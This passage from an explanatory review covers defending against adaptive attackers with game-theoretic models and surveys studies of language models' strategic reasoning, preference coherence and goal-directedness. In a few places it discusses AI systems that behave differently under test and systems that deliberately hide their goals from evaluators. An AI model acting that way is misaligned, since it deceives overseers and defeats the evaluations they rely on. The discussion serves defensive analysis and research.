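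Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows how the tests work, so these gains don't depend on secrecy. But strict tests also rejected senders who really were random, and the receiver lost income by refusing their offers. No single setting was best against every kind of sender, and some settings reduced the receiver's earnings from a deceptive sender by more than half. A defender would have to choose the settings without examples of the deception it fears. The threat to refuse everything works only if the attacker wants something from the defender, so minimax is the more natural fallback for a guard.

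### What a defender can watch for

Several patterns should make a defender suspicious, although each has other possible causes.

| Observation | What it may mean | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attackers return to similar targets more often than failed ones | They are learning from results | They have lasting preferences for certain targets |
| Fitted weights change sharply between periods or have an implausible sign | Attackers are adapting | The data cover too few levels of coverage |
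| λ is low where mistakes are cheap and high where they are costly | The attacker is faking mistakes | The model uses the wrong utility function |
| Attacks change soon after the defender acts on the model | The attacker has dropped an act | He has learned about the new plan |
| Losses are higher than predicted | The model no longer fits | The payoffs were wrong |

The defender can reduce the ambiguity by working out in advance what the model predicts after each change of plan. In the example with a feigned λ of 0.24, the model predicts that 39% of attacks will fall on A once its coverage reaches 85%. If the attacker stops pretending entirely, every strike will hit B. Under the model, seven such strikes in a row would happen only about 3% of the time, but by then the defender has lost about 3.8 more than under minimax. A more patient attacker could strike A one time in five and still earn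 3.02 per attack. The defender would then need about 27 attacks before the shortage of strikes on A exceeded two standard errors.

Some failures don't show up in the defender's own data. The type-A poacher who always imitates type B leaves the same record as a real type-B poacher, and the defender's losses match its forecast. Only outside evidence, such as black-market prices, could show that a better plan was available. Adaptation can also go unnoticed if some attackers become bolder while others become more cautious, because the overall frequencies may stay the same.

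The most dangerous attacker behaves like a weak opponent in many minor incidents and waits for one that matters. Until then the attacker passes every test, and a single attack may end the game before the defender can use what it has learned. AI systems that behave differently under test pose the same difficulty. A defender can't rely on detection here and has to limit in advance how much it could lose to a perfect opponent.

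## Measuring how deeply language models reason about opponents

Researchers have tested language models on many of the games that economists designed for people, and fitted level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal response models to the results. A defender who expects the attacker to be a language model could start from these estimates. But the estimates vary widely with the game, the wording of the instructions and the software around the model, and some of the most striking ones measure something other than depth of reasoning.

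### Reasoning models and standard models

*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) compared three standard language models with three reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. Each model played each version of the guessing game 100 times, in separate conversations. The table gives the estimates of τ, the average number of thinking steps in the cognitive hierarchy model. The last column comes from 16 two-person guessing games, and the bottom row comes from earlier experiments with people.

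| | 2/3 of the average | 1/2 of the average | 4/3 of the average | 2/3, two players | Two-person series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 7.09 | 2.84 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking (reasoning) | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.94 |
| Gemini Flash Thinking 2.0 (reasoning) | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0 | 1.86 | 1.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.87 | not tested |
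| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not tested |
| People | 0 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0 | 1.78 |

The reasoning models usually have higher estimated depths than the standard ones, and o1-preview usually has a higher estimate than people. The individual estimates are less reliable than these comparisons. The first human estimate is 0, which would mean that everyone guessed at random, but it comes from Nagel's players, many of whom clearly reasoned one or two steps. In the same column, the 95% interval for Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking runs from 0 to 4.23.

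The figure of 7.09 is also misleading because one step of reasoning is enough to reach 0 in the two-player version, but under the fitted model a guess of 0 can only come from a very long chain of steps.

When the target is four-thirds of the average, the equilibrium is 100 and each step of reasoning leads to a higher guess. Every model's estimated depth of reasoning fell sharply in this version. Kader and Lee suggest that the models' training data mostly covered versions in which guesses fall with each step. That is plausible, but people's estimated depth is also low in this version.

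The ranking also changed in the 11–20 game. Gemini Flash Thinking matched or exceeded people, while o1-preview and Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking often chose the level-0 request of 20 or a number that fitted no level. So a defender could not have predicted a model's play in this game from its depth in the guessing game, just as Georganas and colleagues found for people.

Kader and Lee also had groups of 11 copies of a model play ten rounds with feedback. All the models except Gemini 1.5 ended close to the equilibrium, and the reasoning models got there faster. As with Nagel's players, the models could have moved toward the equilibrium by adjusting to the last average, without thinking any further ahead.

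### Estimates that change with the game

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a broader study, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, in which 22 models played each of 13 games 30 times. Jia and colleagues fitted a truncated quantal response equilibrium, a relative of quantal cognitive hierarchy in which a level-k player has precision γ × k, so deeper players are more precise by assumption. They estimated τ and γ separately for each game. The table shows τ for four of the models in five of the games.

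| Game | o1 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive (zero-sum) | 4.74 | 1.31 | 0.08 | 1.54 |
| Cooperation, high payoff | 0.63 | 4.23 | 4.23 | 0.14 |
| Mixed motives, high punishment | 0.07 | 3.94 | 1.32 | 0.54 |
| One side moves first | 2.85 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Coordination with an unknown partner | 4.23 | 4.23 | 4.23 | 1.97 |

Jia and colleagues rank o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 as the strongest models overall, but each scores near the bottom of the scale in at least one game. In the last game, six models tie for the top score of 4.23. Jia and colleagues say that models that tie for first consistently chose the best strategy, so 4.23 is probably the highest score that game can measure.

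Low scores are ambiguous too. The mixed-motive games include the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player who wants only its own payoff should defect at every level above 0. The fitting program will therefore assign a low level to a model that cooperates, even if the model reasoned perfectly well and cooperated because it values the joint outcome.

Adding a personal description to the instructions also changed the estimates. GPT-4o scored higher when the instructions gave it a female identity than when they gave it a male one. The conference version, *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025), reports that Gemini 2.0 reasoned less deeply when it was assigned a minority sexual orientation. Because these details changed the estimates without changing the payoffs, a defender who measures τ under one set of instructions can't assume it will hold under another.

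### Precision estimates and missing answers

A paper posted in March 2026 fitted λ to seven language models and reported, among other things, that Kimi K2 timed its betrayals strategically. After going back to the raw transcripts, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) withdrew that finding and several others in a corrected version, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*.

The original software limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (roughly, pieces of words). Reasoning models often reached the limit before giving an answer, and the software then silently filled in a fixed move. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it filled in "defect" for 78% of Kimi K2's rounds.

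In the other main game, which involves bluffing, each player privately receives a value from 1 to 6, claims that value or a higher one, and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge. Five models gave enough real answers to estimate λ, which ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. But the estimates still use a payoff formula from the first version that differs from the payoffs in the models' instructions. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also found that a fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices as well as or better than any version of QRE they tried. They no longer treat λ as a measure of rationality.

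In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the estimated λ was 0 for all six models with usable data. A λ of 0 normally means random choice, but about nine in ten valid answers were cooperative. As in the earlier example of attackers who clearly favour one target, this mismatch suggests that the formula used the wrong payoffs. The formula gave little weight to future rounds and none to any preference for cooperation.

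A language model generates text by scoring possible next tokens and drawing one at random, using a rule with the same form as the logit rule. Operators can adjust the randomness of the draw with a setting called temperature. Fitted precision therefore reflects both the model's own tendencies and the temperature, a complication that doesn't arise with people. Pechon-Elkins and Chun varied the temperature for Claude Haiku and saw no clear trend in its bluffing, but ten games at each setting were too few to separate the effect of temperature from the model's own tendencies.

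They also rewrote the instructions for the bluffing game without changing the incentives. The table shows how often the models bluffed with a low value.

| Instructions | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Story with claims, challenges and the word "bluff" | 8% | 59% |
| Formal description | 67% | 59% |
| Bare payoffs | 65% | 58% |

The rewording completely changed one model's behaviour but hardly affected the other's. The reworded versions also displayed the legal range of claims more prominently, which may have caused the change instead of the removal of the story. Either way, an analyst who saw only the first row would badly underestimate how often GPT-4o-mini bluffs elsewhere.

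### Games in which every level acts differently

Many familiar games can't show how deeply a player reasons, because several levels choose the same action. Suppose two players each claim a share of some items and get nothing if their claims overlap. If level 0 claims a certain bundle, level 1 should claim everything else, and level 2 should claim the original bundle again, so an observer can't tell level 2 from level 0. The two-target game has the same problem.

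Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, call a game distinguishable up to level K if the actions of levels 0 to K are all different. They built four games that meet this condition up to level 9 or 10.

| Game | Rules | Actions from level 0 upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | Request 50 to 70 and receive it, plus 24 for being exactly 2 below the opponent or 8 for exactly 1 below | 70, 68, 66 … 50 |
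| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10 and pay the bid either way; the higher bid wins 12, and a tie pays 6 | 0, 1, 2 … 10 |
| Demand game | Demand 1 to 20; both get their demands if these total 20 or less, otherwise the lower demand gets 80% | 20, 19, 18 … 11, then 9 |
| Ring | Five players in a circle choose 1 to 20 and receive it, plus 10 for being exactly 3 below the left neighbour or 3 for exactly 7 above the right one | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

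In the first three games, a model could notice the constant step and jump straight to the answer. That shortcut fails in the ring game. Someone who expects both neighbours to choose 11 would get 18 in total from choosing 8, but 21 from choosing 18, so the sequence jumps from 11 to 18. A model that kept subtracting 3 would go wrong from level 4.

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro in August 2026. In one condition, they told the model its opponent's level, from 0 to 9, and counted the answer as correct if the model played exactly one level higher. Three of the models were right 84% to 93% of the time, except in the ring game, where Gemma was right 71% of the time. People rarely go beyond three steps, but these models went to nine or ten with little loss of accuracy. Gemma did worse at the last two.

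Sonnet 4.6 scored only 41% to 54%, but was within one level of the right answer at least 91% of the time in every game. It did well up to level 4. Beyond that, its individual best responses were correct, but it usually stopped one step short. For example, when told that it faced a level-5 opponent, it tended to play as a level-5 player would instead of responding to one.

The instructions may be the cause. Zhang and Sarkar described the reasoning of opponents at levels 0 to 3 in ordinary words, such as "a basic strategic thinker", but used the level number from level 4 up. Sonnet's trouble also began at level 4, and they acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of depth.

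An error of one step in reasoning can substantially reduce a player's payoff. Against a level-5 opponent in the modified 11–20 game, who requests 60, the best reply is 58, which earns 82, while also requesting 60 earns only 60. In the two-target game, a level-5 defender guards A, so the attacker should strike B, but an attacker who stops one step short strikes A.

### Working out the level from past moves

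In the other condition, the models received no description of the opponent but could look up 30 of its past moves, which Zhang and Sarkar had drawn from a quantal response rule. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models were told the opponent's level and when they had to infer it from the least noisy histories. The bottom row, calculated from the published rules, gives the score of a player who knows the opponent's exact probabilities and always chooses the reply with the highest expected payoff.

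| | Modified 11–20: told / inferred | Auction: told / inferred | Demand game: told / inferred | Ring: told / inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |
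| Perfect best responder | 100 / 80 | 100 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 44 |

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that inferring the level from play sharply reduces accuracy. The bottom row suggests a different reading. They count an answer as correct if it is the best reply to the opponent's intended move, but a good player should allow for the opponent's errors.

In the auction, for example, a level-4 opponent bids 4 about 63% of the time, 5 about 23% of the time and more than 5 about 13% of the time. The answer scored as correct is 5, which earns 4.0 on average. A bid of 6 earns 4.9, because it also beats the opponent's bids of 5. For eight of the ten opponents, the best reply is one level above the answer scored as correct. A perfect best responder would score 10%, or 90% if answers one level off also counted. The four models scored 10% to 18%, or 78% to 90% with answers one level off included.

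In the demand game, the best reply is always at least two steps away from the official answer or matches no level, so excellent play would score about as low as the models did (under 3%). Even in the modified 11–20 game, Zhang and Sarkar count it as a failure that the models requested 70 in 64 of 80 trials against a level-9 opponent, when the official answer was 50. But requesting 70 guarantees 70, while requesting 50 earns about 68 on average against that opponent's actual mixture of moves.

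This doesn't prove that the models calculated the best reply. In the ring game they matched the official answers more often than a perfect best responder would, so they must sometimes have replied to the opponent's most common move and given up some payoff. Comparing average earnings would show how well they did. Until someone makes that comparison, a defender shouldn't take the low scores as evidence that language models are poor at exploiting opponents whose moves they can observe.

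Zhang and Sarkar also compared the models' written reasoning with their choices. When the models knew the opponent's level, their actions almost always matched the beliefs they had written down. Monitoring that reasoning might therefore help predict a model's move in simple games like these, although the comparison leaves out trials in which the belief or the action matched no single level. When the models were given past moves, they were more accurate in trials where they wrote that the opponent was reasoning about them. Sonnet's accuracy was 40% with such statements and 19% without, but it made them in only 6% of trials, and they may have been more common in the easier ones.

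### Familiar games, model size and play over time

A model trained on thousands of discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma can give the textbook answer without working it out. Nie, Luo and colleagues tested this in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (May 2026), using Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that did well on named games. They gave it anonymous tables of random payoffs for zero-sum games and asked for an equilibrium strategy for each side. An answer succeeded if neither side could gain much by switching strategies.

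| Method | 2 × 2 | 3 × 3 | 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, best of four answers | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Choose every action equally often | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Always play the single safest action | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 games | 100% | 97% | 61% |

The problem with one guard and two targets is a 2 × 2 game of this kind. The untrained model would have done better by following a crude rule. Showing it three solved examples reduced its success on 2 × 2 games from 34% to 10%. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, did even worse, but only 8% of its answers were in the required format, so its score is weak evidence about its reasoning.

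Teo (2026), in the June working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared six sizes of an older model family, Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Guesses in the two-thirds game mostly fell as size increased, which suggests deeper reasoning, but two of the six broke the pattern.

The largest model guessed 44.4 at every temperature, which falls between level 0 and level 1 on the level-k scale. But 44.4 is also two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, the highest guess left after ruling out impossible guesses twice. The model may have taken two steps of a different kind of reasoning, which level-k can't represent. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 when its parameters were heavily compressed and about 44.5 when they were less compressed. An analyst would have classified the first version as close to equilibrium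 and the second as hardly strategic.

Teo also concludes that these models keep one level throughout a game and don't update as they play. The evidence comes from a game in which four players repeatedly decide how much to put into a shared pot. People's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, while those of models of every size rose slightly. The largest model kept contributing even when the instructions announced the final round.

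This is weaker evidence against learning than it looks. People cut their contributions partly because others in the group contribute little, but each model played with copies of itself and had fewer free riders to react to. When Teo stated how much the others would give, the largest model adjusted its contribution about as much as people do. The guesses of Kader and Lee's models also changed a lot over ten rounds of the guessing game. Teo also points out that stronger models in another benchmark stopped cooperating in the last round when they knew it was the last.

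### Prompts, training and tools

A measured depth describes the whole system, including the instructions, and not only the model's parameters. The simplest way to change the system is to ask a standard model to reason step by step. In Jia and colleagues' zero-sum game, this raised the estimate for Claude 3 Opus from 1.13 to 4.26, but in a signalling game it lowered the estimate from 3.62 to 1.49. Step-by-step reasoning tended to help models that started with low estimates. In the conference version, Jia and colleagues found that longer reasoning didn't consistently lead to better decisions.

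Zhang and Sarkar describe K-Level Reasoning, a 2025 method that prompts a model to reason recursively about its opponents in guessing, auction and negotiation games. The negotiation game can't distinguish level 2 from level 0, so a better result there need not mean that the model reasoned more deeply. Still, Zhang and Sarkar's own experiment shows how much instructions can contribute, because the models carried out nine or ten steps of reasoning once the prompt told them how far to go.

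Further training can also help. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, practice on tiny games raised success on 5 × 5 games from 0% to 33%, even when only the first answer counted. Tools might make that training unnecessary, since a standard linear program solves all of these games exactly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that studies of strategic behaviour have typically used models without added reasoning methods or tools. An attacker who can write and run code could compute a best response that the model alone would miss.

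An attacker built around a model may therefore reason more deeply than a low estimate from the bare model suggests. Conversely, a high estimate obtained with careful instructions may not carry over to a system that has to identify its opponent and the payoffs on its own.

### From an estimate to a prediction

The cognitive hierarchy describes a mixture of people, but a hundred answers from one language model all come from a single set of parameters. In Teo's guessing game, each model's answers clustered at one or two numbers, and raising the temperature widened the clusters without reproducing the human mixture. A defender who used the human formula would expect a variety of attackers, even though thousands of copies of one model might all make the same choice.

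The models' errors also differ from people's. People stop reasoning early or choose noisily, whereas Sonnet 4.6 followed long chains of reasoning accurately and then missed by one, and a Qwen model repeatedly answered 44.4. Such regular errors are easy to exploit, but a new prompt or model version can suddenly remove them.

These experiments also omit most features of a security problem. The games are small, the rules state the payoffs, and a wrong move has no real consequences. The newest models tested, such as DeepSeek v4 Pro, are not the strongest of late 2026. Jia and colleagues' game in which one side moves first and the other sees the move is the closest match to an attacker who has watched the guard. In that game, o1 scored 2.85, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.5 to 0.6. Even that game doesn't test how a model responds to a randomised plan.

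A defender can run that test directly by showing the system many coverage plans, with the payoffs stated, and recording which target it chooses each time. Varying the wording, the temperature and the available tools would show whether one λ or one set of SUQR weights fits all the conditions. Checking that every recorded choice matches a real answer would avoid the mistake that made Kimi K2 appear to reason strategically. If the fitted values change with the wording, their average is not a safe basis for giving up the minimax defence.

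## Whether a learned system has stable goals to model

Quantal response and level-k both assume an attacker with fixed payoffs. Their predictions mean little unless the attacker acts on those payoffs, or something close to them, in every situation the defender cares about. Experimenters can pay human subjects and expect them to want the money. A language model has no such obvious interest, and its instructions can change what it pursues from one conversation to the next.

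### A system that only looks random

In the two-target game, suppose the defender covers A 77.5% of the time and the attacker is a language-model system that sees this. Half the time, its instructions lead it to value a success at A at 10 and a success at B at 1. The rest of the time, these values are reversed. The system best-responds in both cases. Under the first instructions, its expected payoff is 2.25 from A and 0.78 from B, so it always strikes A. Under the second, its expected payoff is 0.23 from A and 7.75 from B, so it always strikes B.

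A defender who pools the record sees half the attacks fall on A. If the defender assumes the usual payoffs of 10 and 4, the best-fitting λ is 0. Concluding that the attacker chooses at random, the defender guards A all the time and expects to lose 2 per attack. But once A is fully guarded, the system does better at B under either set of instructions, so every attack hits B and the defender loses 4 per attack.

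A defender who knew both sets of values, but not which applied on a given day, could cover A just under 10/11 of the time and lose about 2.27. A defender who also knew the day's instructions could plan separately for each set and lose only about 0.64 on average.

Language models seem to change their preferences with the role they play. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) argues that the preferences a model displays may belong to the persona it has adopted. In its experiments, a pattern in two models' internal activity predicted which tasks they would choose. Strengthening that pattern while a model played an evil persona made the model more evil, so the pattern seems to track whatever the current persona favours.

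### Telling noise from changing goals

The two explanations make different predictions once the defender looks beyond one pooled record.

| Observation | Stable goal, low precision | Goal depends on context, high precision |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating exactly the same situation | Choices vary | Choices are nearly always the same |
| Rewording the situation but keeping the payoffs | Choice frequencies stay the same | Choice frequencies may change sharply |
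| Pooling choices between pairs of targets | Majority choices never form a cycle | Majority choices can form a cycle |
| Raising the stated stakes | The better target becomes more popular | Little change if the system values something else |

A system's choices form a cycle when it usually picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Suppose three contexts are equally common, and the system ranks the targets A, B, C in the first, B, C, A in the second and C, A, B in the third. Its preferences are consistent within each context, but in the pooled data it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two times in three each. The logit rule can't produce this pattern from fixed payoffs, because it makes an option the majority choice only if its payoff is higher. The absence of cycles proves less, because many mixtures of goals don't create any, and choices between only two targets never can.

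The higher-stakes test assumes that noisy choosers make a mistake less often when it would lose them more. With λ = 0.2, an attacker picks the better of two targets 55% of the time if it is worth one point more, and 88% of the time if it is worth ten points more. The test can't detect the goals of an attacker whose λ is exactly 0, and McKelvey and colleagues' human subjects hardly responded when the experimenters quadrupled the payoffs. A system that fails the test may therefore have stable goals.

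Preferences and precision are hard to separate even with good data. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated both at once from three language models' choices in games about shared resources. A small contribution to a common pot might mean that the model gives little weight to the other player, or that it failed to plan ahead. The researchers made the preference weights add up to one to keep their scale separate from precision. They ran 100 scenarios in each game ten times to measure how much choices vary when nothing changes, and another 400 scenarios once to see how the models trade one aim against another.

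### Whether preferences become more coherent with capability

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known evidence that language models have stable preferences. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They then fitted a model related to quantal response, with normally distributed errors, that gives each outcome an average utility and a spread around it.

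Larger models' choices fitted a single utility scale better. In the largest models, preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for coin flips. The value these models gave to a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible outcomes. This matters because quantal response assumes that attackers compare expected payoffs. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

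Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the rankings remained stable under changes in language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and with long passages of unrelated computer code in the context. They reported high correlations throughout, but only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Their main method also averages over both orders of each pair, which can make a dependence on context look like noise. For example, a model that always picks the first option looks indifferent, although its choices are completely predictable.

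Later work partly supports the trend. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, so the choices had consequences. When the models chose which questions to answer, cycles in their preferences became rarer as capability rose (a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 without some weaker models that mostly chose by position). For work tasks drawn from various occupations, the correlation without such models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models, since a model that chooses by position is incoherent too. But the cause of the incoherence matters to someone predicting an attacker, because a habit of choosing the first option is easy to model once the analyst knows about it.

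*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used a test closer to the defender's problem. It fitted a model of behaviour on two of three framings and predicted choices in the third, then did the same across subject areas. Predicting the choices of more capable language models required less information about the particular setting.

Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using a subset of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes. If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should also prefer an improved version of the first to the second. Ajavi and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

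The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5%. The models correctly identified the better of two versions of the same outcome 97% of the time. Pass rates didn't rise steadily with size within the GPT-5.4 family, but they rose a lot when the models could reason before answering.

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
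| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |

The test is strict, since one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. Most failures were local, and a curve that never falls fitted the choices well (an average R² of 0.93). The test can also be too lenient, because a flat line passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80%, but its choices often hardly changed from the worst version to the best.

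Ajavi and colleagues argue that the failures aren't ordinary noise, because models usually chose one option nearly every time and then reversed that choice at the next version. But they set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give its top-scoring answer even when another scores almost as high, so some of the apparently decisive reversals may have been between nearly tied options. Noise less easily explains why pass rates were much higher for outcomes about life and species than for those about religion or personal freedom. Because of that difference, a single λ for all subjects would fit badly.

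### Wording and irrelevant options

Some changes of wording have much larger effects than those Mazeika and colleagues tested. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a vote in which individual and group interests conflict. Each model answered each description 20 times. Overall, the models chose one of the options 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% under the other. A quantal response model based only on the payoffs must predict the same frequency for both. Pooling the answers would give 37%, which is far from either frequency. The effect also varied between families of models, so measuring it in one family doesn't show how another would behave.

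*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) explains why a quantal response model can be exactly right for one prompt and still fail for the next. When a language model answers with a single token, its choice follows the logit rule exactly, with the token scores as payoffs and a precision of 1 / temperature. But the language model calculates new scores for each prompt, and the rule doesn't require them to stay the same when the wording changes.

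In one test, twelve models chose between investments with stated returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently and preferred higher returns and lower risk. But moving an investment within the list could change its score, as could adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one already listed. These changes mainly affected choices between nearly equal options and rarely reversed a strong preference. Stackelberg plans often leave an attacker close to indifferent between targets, so details such as list order could decide which target a language model strikes. All twelve models were also risk averse, to different degrees, so an analyst who assumed that they cared only about average returns would mistake their caution for error.

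### From rankings to behaviour

A model's consistent ranking of outcomes might not guide what it does outside the test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings for seven models, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Judges who didn't know about the promises compared texts written for outcomes the model had ranked high with texts written for outcomes it had ranked low.

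The texts for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is about chance. The models were capable of better work, since texts written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time. They also responded to at least some consequences, since promising to fund something harmful made the texts worse. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking shouldn't count as evidence of motivation. But the result concerns effort, and an attacker's choice of target is more like the original ranking task than like writing a better essay.

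Abels and colleagues compared three models' choices in preference tests with their choices in games. In the 15 tests, ten established and five designed for the study, all three models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and another player's. In the games, they gave almost no weight to the other player's payoff, so predictions based on the tests consistently underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves. Predictions based on one game had some value in the others. This suggests that the models have preferences worth fitting, but that a defender should estimate them from strategic choices similar to an attack rather than from a questionnaire.

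### Inconsistent errors in longer tasks

The studies so far mostly concern short choices, whereas an attack may take many steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail on longer tasks by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has bias but no variance. The researchers used "error-incoherence" to mean the share of total error that comes from variance.

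Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models' errors were more inconsistent on questions that took longer reasoning and on programming tasks that took more actions.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain that pattern. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* objects that experiments that sort questions by reasoning length don't establish the paper's conclusion. Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question or task. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent. Differences between questions can't explain that result, but it could still arise if a model reasons longer when it happens to be unsure.

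Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions inconsistency stayed about the same or increased, although this last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Increasing network size reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

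Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced systems are more likely to fail erratically than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, shows little about goals. If one model has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4, and a better model has 0.8 and 1.2, the better model's error-incoherence is 60% instead of 20%, although it is more consistent and closer to the target. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because its behavior never varies. The critique also objects that the study assumes away systems that deliberately hide their goals. Such a system could answer the study's questions correctly and show no bias.

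The measure also combines random error with responses to context, which a defender needs to separate. For the knowledge questions, the worked examples in the prompt changed between attempts, so the variance includes both. The system that attacks A under one set of instructions and B under another would have a high variance if the instructions changed between attempts, even though it best-responds each time.

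Even so, the study is a reason not to estimate λ from short choices and apply it to a long operation, where small errors can accumulate. It is weaker evidence that no stable goal exists, because the tasks all had a known correct answer and the researchers believe that training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, most errors of more capable systems could eventually come from consistently pursuing that wrong goal.

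### Ability and the use of ability

A model can also do badly because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give a tower of 15 centimetres, and the model measures blocks well enough to build one of 18. If it builds one of 17, its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gained two of the three centimetres it could have added. A model that measures poorly could still score 1 if it did as well as its measuring skills allowed.

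Researchers tested eight models on four simulated block-building tasks. They tested skills such as measuring and planning separately to estimate how well each model could do on the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead after measuring each one once.

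Goal-directedness was only weakly related to ability. GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when told exactly what to build, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the design. Models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on all four tasks, so the measure seems to capture something fairly stable. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it", but still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

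An analyst who fitted λ to the finished towers would treat these shortcuts as noise, but they have a specific cause, and an operator could remove some of them by giving the model one subtask at a time. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt, not whether the models had goals of their own. The models they tested date from early 2025 or earlier.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that an agent that fails repeatedly may have a goal but lack the ability to reach it, so it examines an agent's internal activity as well as its behaviour. The agent coped with changes that didn't affect a task's difficulty and with tasks that required intermediate goals. But irrelevant objects that resembled a goal distracted it.

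More capable models are therefore more coherent in some respects, but not all. They usually give more consistent answers to short, direct choices, but the evidence is mixed when researchers vary the options. On long or difficult tasks, a more capable model can make fewer errors without its remaining errors becoming more predictable. Most of these studies used models older than the best of late 2026, so these patterns may have changed.

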